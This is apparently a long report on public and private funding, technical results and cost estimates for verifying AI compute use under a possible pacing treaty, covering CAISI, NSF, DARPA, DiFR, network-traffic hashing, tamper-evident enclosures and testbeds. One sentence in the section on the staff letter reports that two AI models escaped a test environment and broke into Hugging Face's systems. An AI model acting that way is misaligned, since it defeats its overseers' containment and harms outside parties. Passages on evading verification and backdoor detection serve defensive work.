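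The budget for fiscal 2027 was still unsettled on 12 November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing spending bills. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) reports that the House proposed about $1 billion for NIST, a cut of $160 million. That figure probably covers only NIST's main research account, since the whole agency got $1.85 billion in 2026. It is unclear what either chamber proposed for CAISI.

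CAISI may become more permanent. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The center would still depend on yearly spending bills for its money, because an authorisation only sets out what Congress may spend.

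In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, asked for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, more than eight times the 2026 ceiling. The figure comes from the institute's earlier proposal for a staff of 184. That is about $457,000 per person, so it presumably covers computing and outside contracts as well as salaries. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, suggested $50–100 million.

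Either sum would bring CAISI's budget close to that of the British institute, but a bigger CAISI would not necessarily do more verification. Most of the extra staff could end up testing models, and the $84 million figure predates the Institute for Progress's proposal that CAISI help lead a verification consortium. The Institute for Progress calls the $84 million a minimum and thinks managing a national response to automated AI research would take substantially more.

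### The National Science Foundation, DARPA and IARPA

The best evidence about the other agencies is indirect. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress said that DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) "should set up" research programmes on AI verification, which suggests that neither agency already had one. The same report says that most promising verification technologies are not yet working prototypes, and that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of the field.

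The key to abbreviations in the National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists seven agency-wide investments, including AI and a cybersecurity programme called Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, but nothing on AI verification. NSF, which had $8.75 billion for 2026, could still fund such research through single grants. A professor could study proofs of training under a general cryptography award, for example, and the agency's budget would not need to mention verification. To find these smaller awards, someone would have to go through NSF's grants one by one. They may also become rarer, because the House proposed cutting NSF by 20% for 2027.

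The closest known DARPA programmes to AI verification, SIEVE and SSITH, both began before 2023, and neither was set up to check AI training. SIEVE covers zero-knowledge proofs, and SSITH, launched in 2017, was for designing processors that resist software attacks. A FlexHEG's checking processor could use both kinds of research.

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2019 to detect hidden backdoors in trained AI models. Such a test might be useful to an inspector, though it would not show how much computation went into the model or what else the data centre was doing. Some of IARPA's and DARPA's work is secret, so a verification programme could exist without appearing in the public record.

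| Agency | Money | Purpose | Share for AI verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10 million in 2026 | AI research, standards and testing | Unknown |
| Rest of NIST's AI work | At least $45 million in 2026 | AI research and measurement | Unknown |
| NSF | $8.75 billion in 2026 | Science in general | Unknown |
| DARPA | Relevant sum unknown | Zero-knowledge proofs, secure processors | Unknown |
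| IARPA | Relevant sum unknown | Detecting backdoors in AI models | Unknown |

The documented total for dedicated American programmes is therefore zero. Adding up the figures in the table would not give a better total, because NSF's budget mostly pays for other work, such as telescopes and biology.

At least one test of verification hardware has received public money, though possibly not from the United States. Amodo describes the red team for Lucid Computing's test racks as "government-funded" but doesn't name the government.

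Export controls create a separate demand for one verification method, checking where AI chips are located. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the rules. The Chip Security Act, which the Institute for Progress wants Congress to pass, would require AI chips to have location checks. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, which had $235 million in 2026, according to a committee summary. This money is for enforcing the controls, and it is unclear whether any of it pays for research on location checks. The Act could get the checks built without public research money, because chipmakers would have to develop them to keep selling their products.

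### The letter from AI company staff

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems increasingly do themselves. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes a version with 1,224 signatures. By 2 August, Willison (2026) counted 1,324.

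The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wanted the option to slow down later but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They said competition puts each company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter came shortly after two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Experts told Nolan that the companies want government-backed guidance that can verify that a slowdown is happening.

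That is effectively a request for verification, although the letter does not use that word. Its central request does not specify an agency, a sum of money or what the tools should check. The last omission is a practical problem for the people building the tools, because a general recomputation system can check several rules, while other tools work for only one. In their reply to the letter, Amodo and Lucid say they need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most. Their examples of such claims are that a set of chips only runs finished models, that the model in use has passed certain tests, and that training follows an agreed code and dataset.

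The letter also does not mention whether the companies would help pay. Their chief executives and chief scientists have more influence over corporate budgets than over Congress, so they could have the companies fund much of this work. A company might reasonably object that rivals and foreign governments would not trust a checking device it had paid for. That objection is weaker if several companies contribute to a common fund and an outsider decides how to spend it.

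### The official response

It is unclear whether the government ever replied to the letter directly. The closest thing to a response is an accord between the White House and the leading AI companies, announced on 29 September together with an executive order. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

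The accord is not binding. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One goal is for the companies to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

Auditors check companies' claims about themselves, so the accord creates some demand for verification in the broad sense. But auditors hired by companies need little new technology, and their findings would not satisfy a rival state. There is no sign that the accord came with research money.

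Six days before the letter, the administration pledged $5 billion to promote the use of AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That is 500 times CAISI's yearly ceiling, although the pledge may cover several years. The official who appeared before Congress that day also said that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027, so a new verification programme would compete for money from a shrinking budget.

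In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter to AI companies calling on them to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could independently verify. Its signatories presented the letter as a stopgap because they expected AI to move faster than governments could.

### A consortium to build the tools

The Institute for Progress wrote its August report in response to *Pacing the Frontier*. Six of the report's 23 recommendations are about verification technology. These are proposals, so none of the sums attached to them counts as announced, awarded or paid.

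The Institute for Progress's central proposal is an AI Verification Consortium led jointly by CAISI and industry. It would decide which claims about AI need checking and by when, give grants to technical teams, and organise shared equipment, prizes and a pilot data centre. The institute expects government, companies and philanthropists to contribute, but does not say how much money the consortium would need or how they would divide the cost.

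| Proposal | Who would run it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | CAISI and industry | Government, industry and philanthropy |
| Shared hardware testbeds | The consortium | AI and cloud companies, by donating equipment |
| Prizes for specific problems | The consortium and CAISI, or a non-profit partner | Philanthropists, perhaps with federal agencies |
| Contest between teams with their own clusters | The consortium | Companies for the hardware, perhaps philanthropists |
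| Verifiable data centre | The consortium | Industry, cloud companies and non-profits, in unstated shares |
| Research on complete prototypes | DARPA | Federal government |
| Research on the underlying science | NSF | Federal government, perhaps with industry |

Philanthropists could set up the consortium without the US government. The institute thinks this would work less well, because leading AI companies may cooperate closely only if the government takes charge, and only governments know what a treaty would have to check. It also argues that government involvement would give people confidence in the technology.

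The institute concedes in a footnote that foreign governments might react in the opposite way. A Chinese official has good reason to be suspicious of a monitoring device that an American agency helped design. Ideally several governments would take part or at least be able to observe, but the institute decides that starting quickly is more important. This is risky because a quick American design could be useless in the one negotiation it was built for, and redesigning it with China's help would use up much of the time saved. The consortium could reduce the risk by publishing its designs from the start, as the 2024 FlexHEG call required of its recipients.

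The testbeds would give teams the real AI hardware they need to test their devices. Rack-scale systems can cost over $3 million each, which is most of what the FlexHEG round awarded. Under the proposal, AI and cloud companies would donate the machines as in-kind support, and researchers could open them, tamper with them and even break them.

### Prizes paid for by philanthropists

A 2010 law lets federal agencies run prize competitions with private money. CAISI could therefore put its name on a competition and provide the judges while a foundation supplied the money, as long as the agency gave the donor no special treatment in return. Prizes are a fairly safe way to fund research that is unlikely to succeed, because the donor pays only if somebody does succeed.

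The Institute for Progress suggests starting with problems that are easy to specify. One is using power, temperature and similar readings to tell whether a data centre is training a model or running a finished one. This may be trivial when the operator is honest, so the institute wants the prize to go to methods that still work when the operator disguises the activity.

The other problem is making cryptographic proofs faster. The institute's precedent is ZPrize, a set of competitions in which companies paid out over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge proofs. Average speeds improved by 2.3 to 11.3 times, and by up to 150 times in one category. These are large gains for the money, but proving a training step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, and even an 11.3-fold improvement would only reduce that to about 90 times.

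Prizes of this sort suit mathematicians and programmers better than hardware firms. A small company would have to build a tamper-resistant enclosure at its own expense and might get nothing back. For hardware, the institute therefore proposes a larger contest, which Lucid and others are developing. It would go roughly as follows:

1. AI companies and governments describe the agreements they might want in future.
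2. Teams submit designs for verification systems, and judges choose the best after looking for weaknesses on paper.
3. Each winning team gets a budget and a small cluster of its own, using less than a megawatt of power.
4. The teams make mock agreements with each other, such as a ban on training new models.
5. They can win prizes by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team broke one.

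ARIA's Arena uses a similar contest to test AI agents, but this contest would test verification methods against people trying to cheat. This contest could still miss the worst attacks, because the teams are unlikely to blackmail each other's employees or hide a backdoor in a chip at the factory. The institute doubts that any mock contest could match what a leading state would actually do.

The contest and the testbeds would produce separate parts. The consortium would build a pilot data centre, in which outsiders could check all the work, to find out whether the parts work together at a reasonable cost. American intelligence agencies would help by trying to defeat it. Their time would be a public contribution even if companies and charities paid for the building.

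### Federal research programmes

The proposal for DARPA is the closest to ordinary public funding. DARPA would pay for complete prototypes that let AI companies prove how they use their chips without revealing secrets. The Institute for Progress compares this to Project Vela, in which DARPA's predecessor, ARPA, developed ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests. ARPA began Vela in 1959, four years before the 1963 test-ban treaty. Vela is therefore a precedent for funding verification technology before there is an agreement to check, which is also the main argument for funding AI verification now.

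NSF would fund the science behind the prototypes, possibly through its X-Labs initiative, which supports independent research organisations working on problems that universities and companies struggle to solve. NSF has already allocated $1.5 billion to X-Labs over ten years, so a verification laboratory would not need new money from Congress. One percent of that allocation would be $15 million, more than three times the FlexHEG round. NSF has not promised verification such a share, and the institute would prefer that NSF not spend the money if private donors fill the gap first.

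Kraprayoon (2025) had made a similar proposal a year earlier in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, calling for a consortium led by DARPA and NSF, with companies contributing models and computing time. The proposal covered AI reliability and agents as well as secure hardware, so verification would have received only part of the money. Kraprayoon also suggested an NSF fellowship costing about $40 million a year, or $5–10 million for a pilot, and thought agencies could begin by moving 5–10% of their existing AI research funds into security and reliability.

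Both proposals rest on the view that companies won't develop this technology by themselves. CNAS had been more optimistic about chip companies in 2024, but two years later there was still no large commercial market for verification. Small federal grants for start-ups could help once a market appears, but for now somebody has to pay for devices that may never sell.

### Canada, the European Union, Singapore and China

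Verification funding in other countries is even harder to trace than in the United States. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The Institute for Progress recommends that they work together on verification and bring in countries with similar institutes, such as China. The members mostly share methods for testing AI models, and it is unclear whether the network has its own research budget.

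| Place | Nearest public funding | Share for AI verification |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute | Unknown |
| European Union | About €9 million for outside help with AI safety testing | Unknown, probably small |
| Singapore | S$50 million for its Digital Trust Centre | Unknown |
| China | Relevant sum unknown | Unknown |

"Unknown" does not mean zero here, and some of the records are not in English.

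Canada announced funding for its institute in 2024. The budget averages C$10 million a year, in the same range as CAISI's, and has to cover all of the institute's work.

The European Union has the clearest need for independent checks of the computation figures that developers report, because its AI Act includes a computation threshold. But the Commission's 2025 tender, worth about €9 million, was mainly for testing whether models could help with things like biological weapons and cyberattacks. Such testing would help enforce the Act without checking those figures.

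Singapore's government set up the Digital Trust Centre in 2022 to develop technologies for sharing and using data without exposing it, and later made it the country's AI safety institute. Of the four, this is probably the most relevant to verification, because an inspector also needs to learn something from data without seeing it. The centre's S$50 million still counts as enabling money, and the government committed it before 2023.

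China matters most for a treaty with the United States, but its spending is the least clear. The Chinese state has probably paid for some enabling research on proofs, since Shenzhen University and Peking University are both public. Whether it also funds monitoring hardware is an open question. The Institute for Progress wanted American officials to raise verification at talks with China planned for September 2026, starting with which technologies each side would accept and whether a third party should do the checking. The answers would help each government avoid paying for devices the other would refuse to install.

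## What the grants have produced

Amodo, which won $1.2 million in the 2024 FlexHEG round, has produced the clearest measurements of any recipient, but they concern devices on network cables, not FlexHEG. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed the award as general support, so it is unclear how much of it paid for this work.

### Amodo's recomputation pilot

Amodo has described its pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, only briefly and without results. The general design is better documented. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, as in the gateway scheme, taps record the traffic and the inspector later picks some of the records at random. For a data centre that claims only to run a finished model, checking a record would go roughly like this:

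1. In advance, the operator and the inspector agree on the model, its settings and its random seeds, the numbers that fix a computer's "random" choices.
2. The operator looks up the prompts and answers behind the chosen hash and sends them to an isolated facility.
3. The facility hashes this material again. If the hashes match, the operator has handed over the real record.
4. The facility runs the declared model on the same prompts and judges whether the recorded answers could have come from it.

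The operator must keep careful records to find the text that each hash covers. Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If the first answer has 120 tokens and the second has 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. Larger groups leave the operator with fewer hashes to store but more work to repeat when one is challenged. An operator could hash a month of traffic together, but would then have to recompute the whole month to answer a single challenge.

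The hashes have to match exactly, but the answers can differ slightly because chips don't round numbers the same way on every run. Amodo uses a method called DiFR ("divergence from reference") to decide whether a difference is small enough that it could come from rounding alone.

### What DiFR can detect

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for checking the output of companies that run language models for customers. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the operator and the checker use the same random seed, they add the same noise, and in the tests they picked the same token more than 98% of the time. When the tokens differ, DiFR measures how far the total for the operator's token falls below the total for the checker's.

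Some invented scores for the next word after "The capital of France is" show how this works:

| Next token | Model's score | Shared noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| a | 3.5 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| Lyon | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The checker gets "Paris". If the operator's record has "a", the gap is 0.1, which rounding could easily explain. If the record has "Lyon", the gap is 2.8, which is much more suspicious. One odd token is weak evidence, so the method caps very large gaps and averages over many tokens. The checker can also feed in the whole answer at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it.

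Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on about a million tokens per set-up, changing one setting at a time. They measured how well DiFR separated altered runs from unaltered ones while wrongly flagging at most 1% of unaltered batches. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The table shows roughly how many tokens the basic version needed to score close to 1.

| Change from the declared settings | Two models with 8 billion parameters | A 30-billion-parameter model on mixed chips |
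|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 100–500 | A few thousand |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 | A few thousand |
| Stored intermediate results rounded to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 | Detected, number not given |
| Slightly more random choices (temperature 1.1, not 1.0) | At most a few thousand | Not reliably detected |

The rounding tests are relevant to a treaty because a model with 4-bit weights needs fewer chips to run. An operator could declare the full-precision model, run the 4-bit version and use the spare chips for something else.

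DiFR did worst on the 30-billion-parameter model when the honest runs came from a mixture of A100 and H200 chips. The harmless differences between the chips were large enough to hide both the change in temperature and a fault that picked 1% of tokens at random from the model's top two choices. Averaging the gaps differently made both problems detectable. Using the same chips and software as the operator also restored strong results, so an inspector would benefit from buying matching equipment.

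A 1% false-alarm rate is fine for a customer who suspects a cloud company of cutting corners, but it is high for a treaty. If an inspector judged each of 3,200 challenges separately, an honest operator would face about 32 false accusations. The inspector would need a stricter threshold or a second test for suspicious results. A single challenge might also contain too little text to detect the 8-bit rounding. With 150 tokens per hash, an inspector would have to pool about 7 to 34 challenges.

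Karvonen and colleagues also have a version that compares compressed samples of the model's internal calculations. It detects 4-bit weights from only two tokens, but the operator has to record extra data, and the comparison can't show that the operator chose the tokens properly.

Both versions need the model's weights, so a rival state's model would have to go into the isolated facility too. The tests also left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up text generation in which a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it. Karvonen and colleagues tried a simple disguise, adjusting the temperature so that a rounded model looked statistically normal. This got past a cruder test but not DiFR, though a state would presumably put more effort into cheating.

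### Recording traffic at full speed

Amodo has published measurements for one component of its system. Connections between AI racks commonly carry 400 gigabits per second, or 595 million packets per second if every packet is as small as possible. In Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing*, engineers sent traffic from one machine to another and tried to hash every packet on a server with 32 processor cores.

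None of the three types of hash kept up with the traffic when packets were 512 bytes or less. Two kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more, and all three kept up at about 9,000 bytes. This is fairly encouraging, because AI data centres often use packets of about that size.

The hashes also have to be long enough that two different packets rarely share one. With *N* possible hashes, the first accidental match should come after about √(π*N*/2) packets. At 595 million packets a second, that takes 9 seconds for a 64-bit hash and about 1,200 years for a 128-bit one. Amodo therefore ruled out hashes shorter than 128 bits.

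The two faster hash types, SipHash and AES-GMAC, use a secret key. If only the inspector's device has the key, the operator will find it hard to forge a record, but can't recompute the hashes to make sure that the device isn't sending out secrets. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed depends on that check. The third type, BLAKE3, works without a key but kept up only with the largest packets.

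Amodo also tried a cheaper option, a network card with its own processor. It reached only about 162 gigabits per second because every packet had to cross the card's memory twice, so Amodo ruled it out for 400-gigabit links. However, Cankaya and colleagues give 100 gigabits per second as the speed of a typical link at the edge of a data centre, so the card might be fast enough for one direction of traffic there.

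The harder problem is the number of links inside a data centre. The server method needs about one bulky machine per link, which Amodo thinks is unlikely to be acceptable where an inspector has to monitor more than 10,000 links. Amodo expects that some schemes will need custom chips or FPGAs (chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture), but it has not yet tested an FPGA version. It also has to decide which parts of the traffic to hash, because if recomputation splits the same data into packets differently, the hashes won't match even when the operator is honest.

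### Enclosures and other hardware

TamperSec, which won a second award in 2026, is developing a sealed enclosure for AI hardware. In a job advertisement on the online forum LessWrong, jonathan h says the enclosure prevents changes to the chip at the scale of nanometres. The work includes designing layers of sensors and conductive tracks. In designs like this, cutting through the case normally breaks a track and sets off an alarm.

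The attack uses a focused ion beam, a laboratory machine that can cut and rebuild tiny circuits. According to jonathan h, such machines can make edits as small as about 7 nanometres, fine enough to alter a leading AI chip. An attacker might use one to disable a built-in restriction or extract a key. The enclosure only needs to detect anyone trying to get at the chip, not stop the beam.

These claims are TamperSec's own. It is not established how often the enclosure detects intrusions or raises false alarms, or how well it handles cooling. In April 2026 Cankaya and colleagues still listed it among "proposed solutions". The second award suggests that at least one of the fund's recommenders liked TamperSec's progress, but it does not measure how well the enclosure works.

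Another project supported by the Survival and Flourishing Fund explored what a device should do once it detects an intruder. The BSides Las Vegas talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) proposed destroying the chip with a small explosive charge, because an attacker with enough time might recover secrets that had only been erased. The talk reported eight tests using an Nvidia P100, which is much older than current AI chips. Some pulverised the chip, while others dislodged it or left it intact.

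The speaker called the approach suitable for immediate deployment, which is hard to accept. The device still had to be made safe to handle and transport, and the experiments tested the charge without a tamper sensor to trigger it. A false alarm would also destroy an expensive chip. The speaker didn't connect the work to any recipient in the FlexHEG round.

It is unclear what Earendil, the largest recipient, produced in its projects on security layers and standards infrastructure. It is also unclear what the grants to the University of Southern California, Oregon State University, and Worcester Polytechnic Institute (with the University of Massachusetts Amherst) produced. Earendil and the universities received 58% of the round.

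The grants may still have produced research, but the fund's list doesn't name the laboratories or researchers. A paper on secure chips from one of these universities therefore can't be attributed to the grant unless the paper acknowledges the funding.

### Lucid's testbed in Europe

Lucid Computing's testbed is designed to test which verification methods survive a determined attack. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the testbed sits inside a government-funded research institute that runs its own computing clusters. Lucid does not name the institute or the country, so it is unclear which government pays. The institute also runs the red team, and Lucid does not see the test plan in advance.

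The first version has two servers with eight H100 chips each. They will carry real work while the red team attacks three kinds of claim:

| Claim | Evidence | Planned attacks that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | A hardware identity for each server, checked against its location | Replacing the firmware, physical tampering |
| How the operator uses them | A signed list of jobs, checked against power and network readings | False power readings, hidden network routes |
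| Which model is loaded | A statement signed by the processors | Forged statements |

An extra controller in each server starts before the main machine, checks its firmware and signs the power readings. A programmable network card limits the traffic and records measurements of it, but not its contents. Another machine compares this evidence with the operator's list of jobs and issues a receipt. Hashes link the receipts, so an operator can't remove one later without being noticed.

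Unlike Amodo's approach, this one relies partly on security features inside commercial processors, which Baker and colleagues distrust, and keeps no copy of the traffic for recomputation. Lucid Computing says it will also develop a recomputation system for the red team to attack.

Lucid has set targets for the project, which is due to last 18 months. The system should detect chips that have moved without permission and network traffic above an agreed limit. Lucid also aims to fix every serious security flaw found during the test cycle. Estimates of computation from power use should be within 10% of the benchmarks. In the treaty example, a 10% error on the data centre's full capacity would be 0.5 million chip-days. Readings that accurate could therefore reveal the missing 3.5 million chip-days, if the operator couldn't falsify them.

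None of these are results yet. Lucid is also frank about the limits of the first version, calling it "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

Lucid Computing has another test site in Sunnyvale, California, where outside researchers can test their own monitoring equipment. Its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers free access to qualified researchers who commit to publishing their findings. The site has one cabinet installed, and Lucid does not guarantee that AI chips will be available. Researchers could use the site to test power sensors or cable security, but they might have to bring their own chips to test recomputation.

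### Who can take credit

Most of these results had more than one source of support. The readiness levels below are rough estimates. Level 3 means an experiment has shown that the basic idea can work, and level 4 means a component works in a laboratory.

| Work | Known support for the work or its developers | Evidence | Readiness level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiFR | MATS, a research training programme; authors at Harvard, FAR AI and Anthropic | Developers' own tests, with public code | 4 |
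| Amodo's traffic hashing | FlexHEG award and ARIA payments to Amodo, share unknown | Amodo's own tests | 4 |
| Amodo's pilot | The same, plus an H200 rack from an unknown source | Amodo's own description | Not established |
| TamperSec's enclosure | Awards in 2024 and 2026; any private investment unknown | TamperSec's own description | Not established |
| Explosive tamper response | Survival and Flourishing Fund and Good Forever Foundation | Speaker's own tests | 3 |
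| Lucid's European testbed | Host institute's cluster and red team; Lucid's own funding unknown | Lucid's own plan | Not established |

DiFR shows why dividing results by grants would be misleading. Karvonen and colleagues did most of the work during the MATS programme, and one of them works at Anthropic, so an AI company may have contributed staff time. Amodo can now use the team's public code for free. If the pilot succeeds, the FlexHEG donors could fairly claim some credit, but so could MATS, possibly ARIA and whoever supplied the rack.

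Lucid's testbed also combines private and public resources. Lucid, a startup, may be spending investors' money on it, while the institute provides space for the equipment and people to attack it. The value of the institute's contribution is unknown, but renting a comparable cluster and hiring an independent red team would probably be expensive for a small company.

### What is still missing

There is no public sign of a complete FlexHEG prototype, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund wanted documented prototypes within 12 months. The known results cover at most parts of the device. Earendil or one of the universities may have built more than is publicly known.

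There is also no sign of a test at the scale of a large data centre. Lucid Computing's two servers have 16 chips in total, and a data centre with 100,000 chips would have 6,250 times as many. Lucid says scaling up is an unsolved problem. It expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices on the cables and ensuring that they are all installed correctly.

Recomputation also lacks the kind of testing that Lucid plans for its other methods, and red-teaming of it has not begun. The algorithms have advanced well, but in a progress report on the field, which Lucid summarises, Amodo rates several other parts as not on track, including physical inspections and the security of the recomputation servers.

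DiFR checks the answers of a finished model, so even a successful pilot would not show how to verify a treaty that limits training. Checking a declared training run would require a different test that compares the weights after each stretch of training and allows for rounding errors that build up over thousands of steps.

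## Estimates of what deployment would cost

The missing pieces would take money and time to build, and only some of them have published cost estimates. These estimates cover a prototype of chip-based verification, test equipment and highly secure data centres. No known estimate covers the full cost of installing verification devices in the data centres that a treaty would apply to.

Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, who have each directed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, gave the figure for chips in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP). The equipment prices come from IFP's August 2026 report. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for sites that protect AI models from theft. Such sites would share some features with a verifiable data centre.

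| What the money buys | Source | Estimate | Stage reached | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-based verification | Ammann and Dalrymple (IFP) | About $30 million over three years | Prototype, TRL 5–6 | Authors' judgement, no breakdown |
| Location checks by software | Ansari, citing an earlier study | Under $1 million over several years | Working service | Several dozen servers around the world |
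| One advanced AI server | Institute for Progress | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Test equipment | Rounded price |
| One rack-scale system | Institute for Progress | Over $3 million | Test equipment | Rounded price |
| Ideal prototyping cluster | Institute for Progress | Tens of millions of dollars | Test equipment | Contents not specified |
| Secure data centre | RAND | Reportedly $37–50 million | Proof of concept | Facility design |
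| Secure data centre | RAND | Reportedly $277–345 million | Enterprise-scale site | Facility design |
| Replacing 4 million H100 chips | Baker and colleagues | $120 billion | Deployment | $30,000 per chip |

Only the top row has a readiness level. The rows don't add up to a total cost, because some overlap and others are alternatives. For example, a chip programme would need some of the test equipment, and monitoring devices outside the chips are partly a way to avoid replacing the chips.

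### The $30 million estimate for chips

Ammann and Dalrymple think a three-year programme could bring a FlexHEG-style device to TRL 5–6. They want either a DARPA-style programme with several competing teams or a single focused research organisation. They warn against spreading the money over unconnected academic grants, which they expect would produce slow, scattered work. The $30 million estimate therefore assumes a coordinated effort.

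The estimate of $10 million a year comes without an explanation of how it was reached, but it is easy to check roughly. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million pays for 40 engineers and no equipment. Forty is a plausible size for a team building a processor, an enclosure and the software for both.

For comparison, Scher and Thiergart rate FlexHEG's feasibility as "medium", meaning that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining technical problems in a year. At $150,000 to $250,000 per person, that would cost at most $30–50 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the estimates are not independent, because Scher and Thiergart based their account of FlexHEG on the 2024 interim report, which Ammann and Dalrymple co-wrote.

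Ammann and Dalrymple are two of FlexHEG's designers, so they know the engineering unusually well. They also want it funded, and a low cost estimate makes that more likely. The *flex HEGs memo* had already proved too optimistic about the design when it forecast convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, though that forecast assumed a concentrated effort, and the work was instead funded through a round of nine separate grants.

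The bigger limitation is that, according to Ammann and Dalrymple, the programme need not produce a device ready for manufacture. It would show that the technology works and help the industry agree on standards, and companies would then build their own versions from open specifications. To get from TRL 5–6 to TRL 9, engineers would have to deal with energy use, speed, maintenance and fitting the device into data centres. These later steps usually cost much more than a prototype.

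Ammann and Dalrymple argue that companies won't develop the technology on their own, yet their plan relies on companies to finish it. A working prototype would remove much of the technical risk, and an agreed standard would reassure a chipmaker that its rivals were developing it too. But the chipmaker would still need a reason to spend the money, such as a law, a treaty or customers who insist on the device.

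### What a redesigned chip would cost

There is no known public dollar estimate for redesigning a leading AI chip to support verification, for certifying it, or for the extra cost of each chip. Ansari says that the feasibility study leaves out economic costs, but it reports some engineering figures, which suggest that the extra silicon would be fairly cheap.

One proposed design places thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls some essential circuitry and shuts it down when the chip's licence runs out. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, equal to 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Even if the chip's whole $30,000 price went on silicon and rose in proportion, the blocks would add only $150.

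Ansari suspects that 40,000 transistors per block is too few. Attackers can extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use, or make it skip a check by briefly disturbing its voltage, and defences against both take up space. But doubling the size of every block would raise the cost to only $300 a chip.

The loss of speed could matter more. Ansari found no published work on how much a FlexHEG's checking processor would slow the AI chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that owning and running a typical one-gigawatt American AI data centre costs $8.5 billion a year. If a verification device made every chip in it 1% slower, the owner would lose computing capacity worth about $85 million a year.

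The cheapest approach would be to adapt counters already in H100 chips, which track operations, memory use and power. This would need little new silicon. But the manufacturer built them for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware. Ansari considers this the weakest option against an operator who wants to cheat, though it might be good enough for domestic rules.

The cost of certification is also hard to estimate because current practice falls far short of what a treaty would need. Security experts told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to attack their products. Companies that pay outsiders to find flaws rarely offer more than $100,000, even for critical ones. A state might spend millions looking for such a flaw and would have no reason to report it. Certifiers would also have to confirm that the manufactured chip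 matched the approved design, since a rival state would not trust the manufacturer.

If chips with faulty security features were certified by mistake, their owners might have to replace every one. Baker and colleagues illustrate the cost with the $120 billion figure in the table, which they calculated by multiplying the approximate number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023 by the price of an H100. This isn't a forecast of what verification would normally cost. However, it is 4,000 times the price of the proposed prototype programme, which is a strong reason to spend more on testing before anyone installs the chips.

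### Test equipment and secure facilities

The Institute for Progress doesn't describe its ideal prototyping cluster, but the clusters in its proposed contest, at less than a megawatt each, give some idea of the size. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so one megawatt can run about 770. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost about $23 million, not including cables, cooling or a building. Chips for five teams with clusters of that size would cost about $115 million, although companies might lend or donate them.

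This also shows how little equipment the $30 million chip programme could afford. If it had to buy its own ideal cluster, it might have almost nothing left to pay engineers. A few servers would be enough to test an enclosure or a processor, but not to find out how thousands of devices behave together.

The Institute for Progress gives no price for its verifiable data centre and expects a complete prototype to require a series of pilot projects. The most similar facility with a price is the inference data centre in RAND's report. It is designed to meet Security Level 5, which should protect a trained model even from the most capable states. The design divides the system into parts connected by data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Mathematical proofs support the rules for moving information between the parts.

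A recomputation facility would need similar protection because it would hold a rival's model weights, so the reported $37–50 million is a reasonable first guess for a small one. However, RAND estimated only the cost of protecting secrets, for an owner who already trusts the machines in the data centre. Under a treaty, the inspector also has to trust the machines, and has good reason to suspect any that the inspected state supplied.

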